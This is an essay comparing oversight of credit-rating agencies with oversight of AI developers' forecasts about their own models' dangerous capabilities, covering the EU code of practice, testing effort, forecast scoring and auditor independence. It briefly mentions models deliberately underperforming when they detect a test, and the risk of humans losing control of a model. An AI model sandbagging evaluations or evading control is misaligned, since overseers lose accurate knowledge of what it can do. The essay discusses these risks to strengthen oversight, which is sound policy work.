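KBRA, founded in 2010 as an alternative to the three large agencies, rated the top tranche of a Tricolor security AAA a few months before the company failed. The rating is a serious embarrassment for KBRA, but Tricolor's bankruptcy isn't itself a default on the bonds. The AAA tranche is repaid from the car buyers' loan payments, so it can still be repaid in full if the loans are real and belong to the bondholders.

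An agency that checked a sample of loan files, as section 933 encourages, might discover invented borrowers, but it could miss that a lender had pledged the same loan to two creditors, because each file would look correct. Detecting a double pledge requires comparing the lists of loans held by different creditors.

First Brands is much weaker evidence against the agencies. Moody's and Standard and Poor's rated it in the B range, well into junk, until shortly before it filed for bankruptcy. About one in fourteen companies rated B defaults within a year, so one such default is not surprising. The agencies are more open to criticism for being late to see the company's billions of dollars of off-balance-sheet borrowing, some of it from private credit firms, though if the company hid its debts, its lenders missed them too.

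Neither case shows that private ratings are inflated, since critics of both have focused on public ratings. The cases also don't show that Egan-Jones would have done better. When it criticized its rivals, it cited no earlier ratings of its own for either company, and it wasn't registered to rate securities like Tricolor's.

### What regulators are considering

The NAIC hired the accounting firm PwC in June 2025 to help design checks on the agencies whose ratings it uses. The draft framework concentrates on the ratings that matter most to insurers' balance sheets and those with the greatest risk of error. The NAIC invited comments on a revised version until 26 October 2026 and aimed to adopt it by the end of the year, according to Mayer Brown. If the framework lets the NAIC discount an agency's ratings, insurers will gain less from choosing a lenient agency. But the NAIC would have to judge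 which agencies are accurate, which is hard to do before a recession.

Europe's main regulation on rating agencies doesn't cover private ratings. In spring 2026 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) asked for evidence on their benefits and on whether secrecy weakens investors' checks and market discipline. Responses were due by the end of May. KBRA's chief rating officer said the firm would welcome full regulation of its private ratings. Several people at the agencies told the Financial Times that they would happily publish private ratings.

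Britain's insurance regulator already lets firms use private ratings to inform their own assessments but not to replace them. After recent meetings with regulators, some British lenders and insurers expected pressure to publish more ratings, although the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates markets, disputed that account.

Publishing private ratings would let investors compare agencies' opinions of the same borrower before it defaults. It would also expose the finances of companies that chose private lenders partly for confidentiality. A regulator could get much of the benefit by requiring separate default tables for private ratings and asking two agencies to rate the same random sample of loans.

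## AI developers' forecasts about their own models

Few people see a private credit rating, so few can check it. Outsiders can also rarely check the forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) companies make about their own products. A capability forecast is a developer's statement, made before it trains or releases a model, of what the model will be able to do. The forecasts that matter most for safety concern dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon.

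If a developer forecasts that a model will be harmless and it turns out to be dangerous, the developer may store it on poorly secured computers or release it without safeguards. Other people then bear a risk they didn't know about, much as buyers of AAA mortgage CDOs did.

### What the European Union's code requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models. These companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to meet the act's requirements in some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta isn't on the list.

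The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to define measurable tiers for each serious risk, based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Signatories must do this for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large numbers of people; and humans losing control of a model. For each risk, a signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions.

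Developers also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before or soon after release. In it they describe how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ in ability.

A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. If it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon be unacceptable, it must first add safeguards, restrict the release or take other suitable steps. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out everything the model can do, and for the accuracy of similar past assessments. A comparable rule for credit ratings would require an agency that had overrated mortgage securities to demand more protection for investors when it next rated them.

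The Commission's powers to demand information, inspect models and order recalls were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Such a forecast is easier to check when the developer defines its tiers precisely. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Its tier for cyberattacks begins when a model can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. METR doesn't recommend this threshold, but a forecast of when a company's model would reach it could be clearly right or wrong.

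### Company frameworks and "cannot rule out"

Many developers have published safety frameworks that set out which safeguards they will add as their models become more capable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored these frameworks against criteria drawn from other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%, and a framework that matched the highest score on each criterion would have received only 54%.

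OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a level called Critical for the most dangerous abilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra might have reached this level in cyberattacks. Reuters reported that the company said it "cannot rule out" the possibility. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September.

The warning was correct by OpenAI's own later judgement, but "cannot rule out" is hardly a forecast, because it fits a 2% chance as well as a 60% chance. If a company said it about ten models and one turned out to be dangerous, nobody could tell whether the company had been too cautious.

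The phrase was useful as a trigger, since OpenAI then required its staff to run Astra in more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing power its researchers gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the kind of training it analysed, but their use of other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power and that the total fell by only about 2%. Delaying work on its best model presumably harmed the company more than a 2% fall suggests. Still, a developer that can move its computers to other work has less reason to hide a warning than the 59.2% fall suggests.

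OpenAI also issued the warning about three and a half weeks before the final classification, when it already had the model and could test it. Like a CCC rating a few months before a default, such a forecast takes less skill than one made a year earlier. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that, before training a major model, companies tell the public or trusted partners how capable they expect it to be and whether it will approach any risk threshold. Companies would have to make these forecasts without testing the model, so the forecasts would show how well each company understands its own technology.

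### OpenAI's automated research intern

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was on track to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements".

OpenAI made the forecast, defined the outcome and scored the result. In its announcement, OpenAI defined "research intern" as a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on help, so a system that finished only one such task in ten could meet it.

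Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told a reporter that he would choose the company's model GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks, according to The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?*. He seems to have had a different test in mind from OpenAI's definition, which doesn't include a comparison with a person.

Much of the evidence OpenAI published concerns how much its researchers use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day that a human in the research organization worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this figure shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An eight-hour run adds the same amount to the total whether the agent succeeds or fails.

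The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI grouped researchers' requests by how long they would have taken a person, and found that agents generally succeeded more often in July than in January. But a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. This is consistent with a definition that allows human direction, although these tasks are shorter than the few days the definition mentions.

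An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Bonds whose ratings an agency has withdrawn raise the same problem. If agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 50 succeed, 20 fail and 30 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents, probably the ones they expect to go well, so the rate is weak evidence of how agents would do on the rest of the researchers' work.

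OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and admits that some are hard to interpret. It also published much more than the law required and supports a rule that would make AI companies report publicly on their progress towards systems that improve themselves. These are points in its favour, and the announcement may well be right, but an outsider can't confirm it. The claim would have been much easier to assess if OpenAI had let an independent group choose fifty research tasks in October 2025, set a pass mark and score the results.

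### How these forecasts compare with ratings

| | Credit rating | Capability forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | An outside agency | The company that builds the model |
| Main conflict of interest | The issuer pays and can go elsewhere | The developer's own business depends on the answer |
| Outcome | Default, which is usually visible to creditors | Passing a threshold in tests that the developer often runs itself |
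| Number of outcomes | Thousands of borrowers | A few thresholds and a few major models |
| Forecaster's control over the outcome | Slight, since a downgrade can make borrowing harder | Considerable, since the developer decides what to train |
| Second opinions | Often one or two other agencies | Few people with the same access |

An AI developer that makes forecasts about its own models is most like a company that rates its own bonds. It has no client who could shop around for a more favorable forecast, but its conflict of interest is larger than a rating agency's, because an honest forecast may force it to delay its most important product, whereas an honest rating may lose an agency a fee.

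A developer knows far more about its models than a credit rating agency knows about a borrower. Confidential information from issuers may have made agencies' ratings more accurate, and a developer has all the comparable information about its own models from the start. The difficulty is getting developers to share their forecasts.

The developer can also make its own forecast come true. OpenAI wanted an automated intern and could assign researchers and computing power to build one, so Altman's statement was partly a plan. Meeting a plan on time shows competence, but it is weaker evidence that the company can predict abilities it isn't trying to build, including many of the dangerous ones.

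### Capability depends on how hard people test

A model's measured ability depends on the tester's effort, whereas a bond's chance of default doesn't depend on how hard an analyst studies it. Suppose a model breaks into a certain computer system on 10% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will usually see it fail. With seven attempts, the chance of at least one success is 52%, and with twenty it is 88%.

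If the threshold is success at least half the time, a developer that allows one attempt and a developer that allows seven can both truthfully report opposite results for the same model, the first placing it below the threshold and the second above. The seven-attempt test is more realistic because real attackers can usually keep trying.

Testers make many choices of this kind, such as which tools the model can use, how long it can work on a problem, and whether to remove the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out a model's full ability. The European Commission's code requires testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and to use methods that reduce the risk that the model deliberately does badly because it has detected a test.

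Creditors know at once when a company misses an interest payment, but weak testing can hide a wrong forecast about an AI model for a long time. If a developer predicts that a model can't help hackers and then tests it lightly, the forecast looks correct until someone else, possibly a criminal, tests the model harder.

### Ten forecasts are too few

Even with perfect tests, a developer makes too few forecasts for anyone to judge its record quickly. Suppose a developer says it is 90% sure of each of ten independent forecasts. An honest forecaster would be right 90% of the time, and an overconfident one only 70%. The table shows how often each would miss.

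| Wrong forecasts out of ten | Honest forecaster | Overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 3% |
| One | 39% | 12% |
| Two | 19% | 23% |
| Three or more | 7% | 62% |

A regulator that penalized three or more misses would catch the overconfident forecaster only 62% of the time and wrongly penalize the honest one 7% of the time. Exactly two misses would barely help it distinguish the forecasters, because both make that many about equally often.

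With forty forecasts, a regulator could penalize any forecaster who missed eight or more. It would then catch the overconfident forecaster 94% of the time and wrongly punish the honest one 4% of the time. But the EU's code requires timelines for four risks, and signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year. Even if every yearly estimate counted as a new forecast, collecting forty would take ten years. The forecasts wouldn't be independent either, since one breakthrough could bring all four dates forward.

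Regulators could get more data by asking developers to predict a new model's scores on a hundred tests. However, a model that is stronger than expected will probably beat most of the predictions at once, much as many mortgages default together in a housing slump. The hundred results might then provide little more information than a single result.

Combining ten developers' forecasts for four risks would immediately produce forty forecasts. These would show whether the industry tends to be overconfident, though not which company is most overconfident. If the industry is overconfident, the AI Office could still ask every developer for a larger safety margin.

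A developer can also avoid misses by giving very wide ranges. A regulator could discourage this by scoring each forecast on the probability it gave to the month when the event happened. A developer that spread its probability evenly over five years would give each month 1.7%. One that spread it evenly over a single year would give each month 8.3%, but would score zero if the event fell outside that year.

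### Publishing the record

Rating agencies must now include withdrawn ratings in their default statistics, and a regulator could apply the same principle to capability forecasts. It could record each forecast with its date and original definition, and keep the record even if the developer later dropped or redefined the goal.

The AI Office already receives much of what it would need to compile a history of each company's timelines and check them against later events. Signatories must send it their full framework and every update within five business days, and each update must include a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes.

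The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Rating agencies that sell access to their ratings objected to publication on similar grounds, and the SEC let them wait a year or two. AI models go out of date quickly, so competitors would probably learn little from a year-old forecast.

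Publishing rating agencies' track records did little to move business between them, and publishing AI developers' forecasting records would probably do even less. Investors dislike bonds that turn out to be riskier than their ratings, but most customers will be pleased if an AI model turns out to be more capable than its developer predicted. Insurers and regulators would have more reason than customers to read the records.

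A developer's good forecasting record also means less for a new kind of ability, just as the AAA grade's record with companies meant little for mortgage CDOs. If a developer correctly predicted that five models in a row couldn't help make a biological weapon, that would be weak evidence about its forecast for a sixth model that was the first to come close to being able to.

### Which way the errors are likely to run

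In most cases where a rating agency was biased, it was too optimistic about borrowers. A developer has reasons to err in both directions.

A developer gains by understating a forecast that would trigger burdensome duties. If it tells the AI Office that its next model may reach a higher tier, it may have to add safeguards or delay the release. It gains by overstating when the audience is investors. Altman's October 2025 forecast came on the day OpenAI finished its change to a public benefit corporation, which opened new ways to raise money, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*.

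The timing doesn't prove that he exaggerated. OpenAI has also publicized the dangers of fast progress. Around the time of the research intern announcement, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Such warnings can also make the technology sound valuable, so it is hard to infer motives from either the forecasts or the warnings.

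A regulator could look for bias by comparing what a developer tells different audiences. Suppose a company tells investors that it will have an automated researcher in 18 months and tells the AI Office that it expects its models to pass the next tier for loss of control in five years. The two statements could both be true, but the company should have to explain how.

Penalties could correct developers' bias towards understating danger, or overcorrect it. Some economists argue that rating agencies gave unduly low ratings after Dodd-Frank because only overly optimistic ratings led to lawsuits. Similarly, if regulators punished developers only for missing a danger, every developer might say that it "cannot rule out" a danger in every model, and the phrase would become uninformative.

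This lesson only partly applies to AI developers, because a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without precautions does 100 times as much harm as taking needless precautions with a safe one. Precautions are then worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. A developer could reasonably treat a model as dangerous while thinking it probably isn't. It should therefore publish its probability estimate separately from its decision, so that regulators can reward accurate estimates and cautious decisions.

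### Refusals and false promises

In 2010 rating agencies refused to accept liability for ratings in prospectuses, and the SEC's staff gave way almost at once because other companies couldn't sell their bonds without them. A single AI developer that refused to publish forecasts would have less power, since a ban on releasing its model would mainly hurt the developer itself. Several large developers could still withhold their models from Europe together, and European businesses that depended on them would press the Commission to give in.

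The code generally requires developers to let independent outsiders test a model. If a company can't find qualified testers after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, it can continue without them, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty. This prevents a shortage of testers from keeping models off the market. It also gives a developer that dislikes outside testing a reason to offer terms that nobody will accept, so the AI Office would need to check those terms.

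The lawsuits over AAA ratings suggest that regulators will find it easier to punish false statements about how a company made a forecast than to punish the forecast itself. The same applies to AI developers. If a developer claims that it tested a model without its safeguards and gave the testers 20 days, regulators can check that against computer logs and with staff. Under the code, developers must describe how they ran each relevant test, provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and keep details of the tests for ten years.

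As in credit, this kind of liability doesn't apply to honest forecasters with poor methods, and it gives companies a reason to promise little. The median score of 18% suggests that many frameworks contain few firm promises that a company could break.

Victims would also find it harder to sue than investors in a bad bond, who can point to a fall in its price. A hospital that lost its records in a cyberattack, for example, would have to show that the attackers used a particular model and that a more honest forecast would have stopped them. Regulators would probably have to do most of the enforcement.

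### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

Outside evaluators are the obvious remedy if developers can't be trusted to judge their own models, but using them reintroduces the problem of who chooses and pays the judge. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for internal controls and an outside auditor, the Associated Press reported. The same month, Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators can see much more than visitors can, but they may come to depend on the company's goodwill.

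The EU's code defines an independent outside evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It is unclear how much paid work counts as financial dependence. The developer still chooses its evaluators, but it must explain its choice to the AI Office and hand over any reports available from them. The evaluators decide whether to publish their findings. Requiring the reports makes a bad one harder to hide, but it doesn't stop a developer from choosing a lenient evaluator.

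*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter rules, under which auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would keep companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and people moving between the industry and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper also recommends urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. Some of its authors work for organizations that test or insure AI systems, so they know the field well but could also gain from a larger market for audits.

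They also describe four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, and only at the highest could they rule out serious deception. The best current practice is at the first level, and nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two. The rating agencies were in a similar position when they accepted banks' loan files without checking the lenders' paperwork, so even a completely independent auditor working at the first level could miss the same kind of error.

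Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to have an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after Enron to oversee company auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) also draws on that board's experience. An AI auditor would often have to both check facts and make forecasts. Company auditing is a good model for checking facts, such as whether a developer ran the tests it described. Credit rating is the better comparison when an auditor has to judge what a model might do after release, because that is a forecast and can't be checked against records.

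AI auditors would be more vulnerable to large customers than credit rating agencies are, because only a few companies develop the most advanced models. An auditor whose only clients were five of these companies, all paying equally, would get 20% of its revenue from each. The SEC bars a rating agency from rating a client that provides 10% or more of its revenue, and an AI auditor would need at least eleven equal clients to stay below that limit. It could reduce its dependence by taking other work, but consulting for the companies it audits would create another conflict of interest. *Outsider Oversight* suggests that an oversight board could ban such consulting and require companies to change auditors regularly.

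The paper also reports support for letting a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests giving early access to a group of auditors whom the developer didn't select. These proposals resemble Senator Franken's board for credit ratings and face the same objection, that auditors would have less reason to do good work if the board sent them clients regardless of quality. A board could judge AI auditors partly by whether later tests found model abilities they had missed, without waiting for a disaster.

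Another proposal would let governments license private organizations that compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed a version called "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from licensed private regulators. This resembles credit rating after 1975, since government rules would again create captive demand and the companies being judged would again pay. The main difference is that the government would set the safety outcomes and could hold a licensee responsible for missing them, whereas the SEC may not regulate the substance of ratings.

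AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers who pick their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead, so that insurers would have their own money at stake when assessing a developer's risks. An insurer that understated a danger to win a customer would have to pay for the resulting harm, whereas rating agencies did not automatically have to pay when bonds they had rated AAA defaulted.

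Insurance would work best for moderate harms. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage and a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $110 million, but the insurer expects to pay only $11 million. The insurer would have little reason to investigate the $100 billion risk, which accounts for most of the expected damage. A higher limit would help only if insurers had enough capital to pay.
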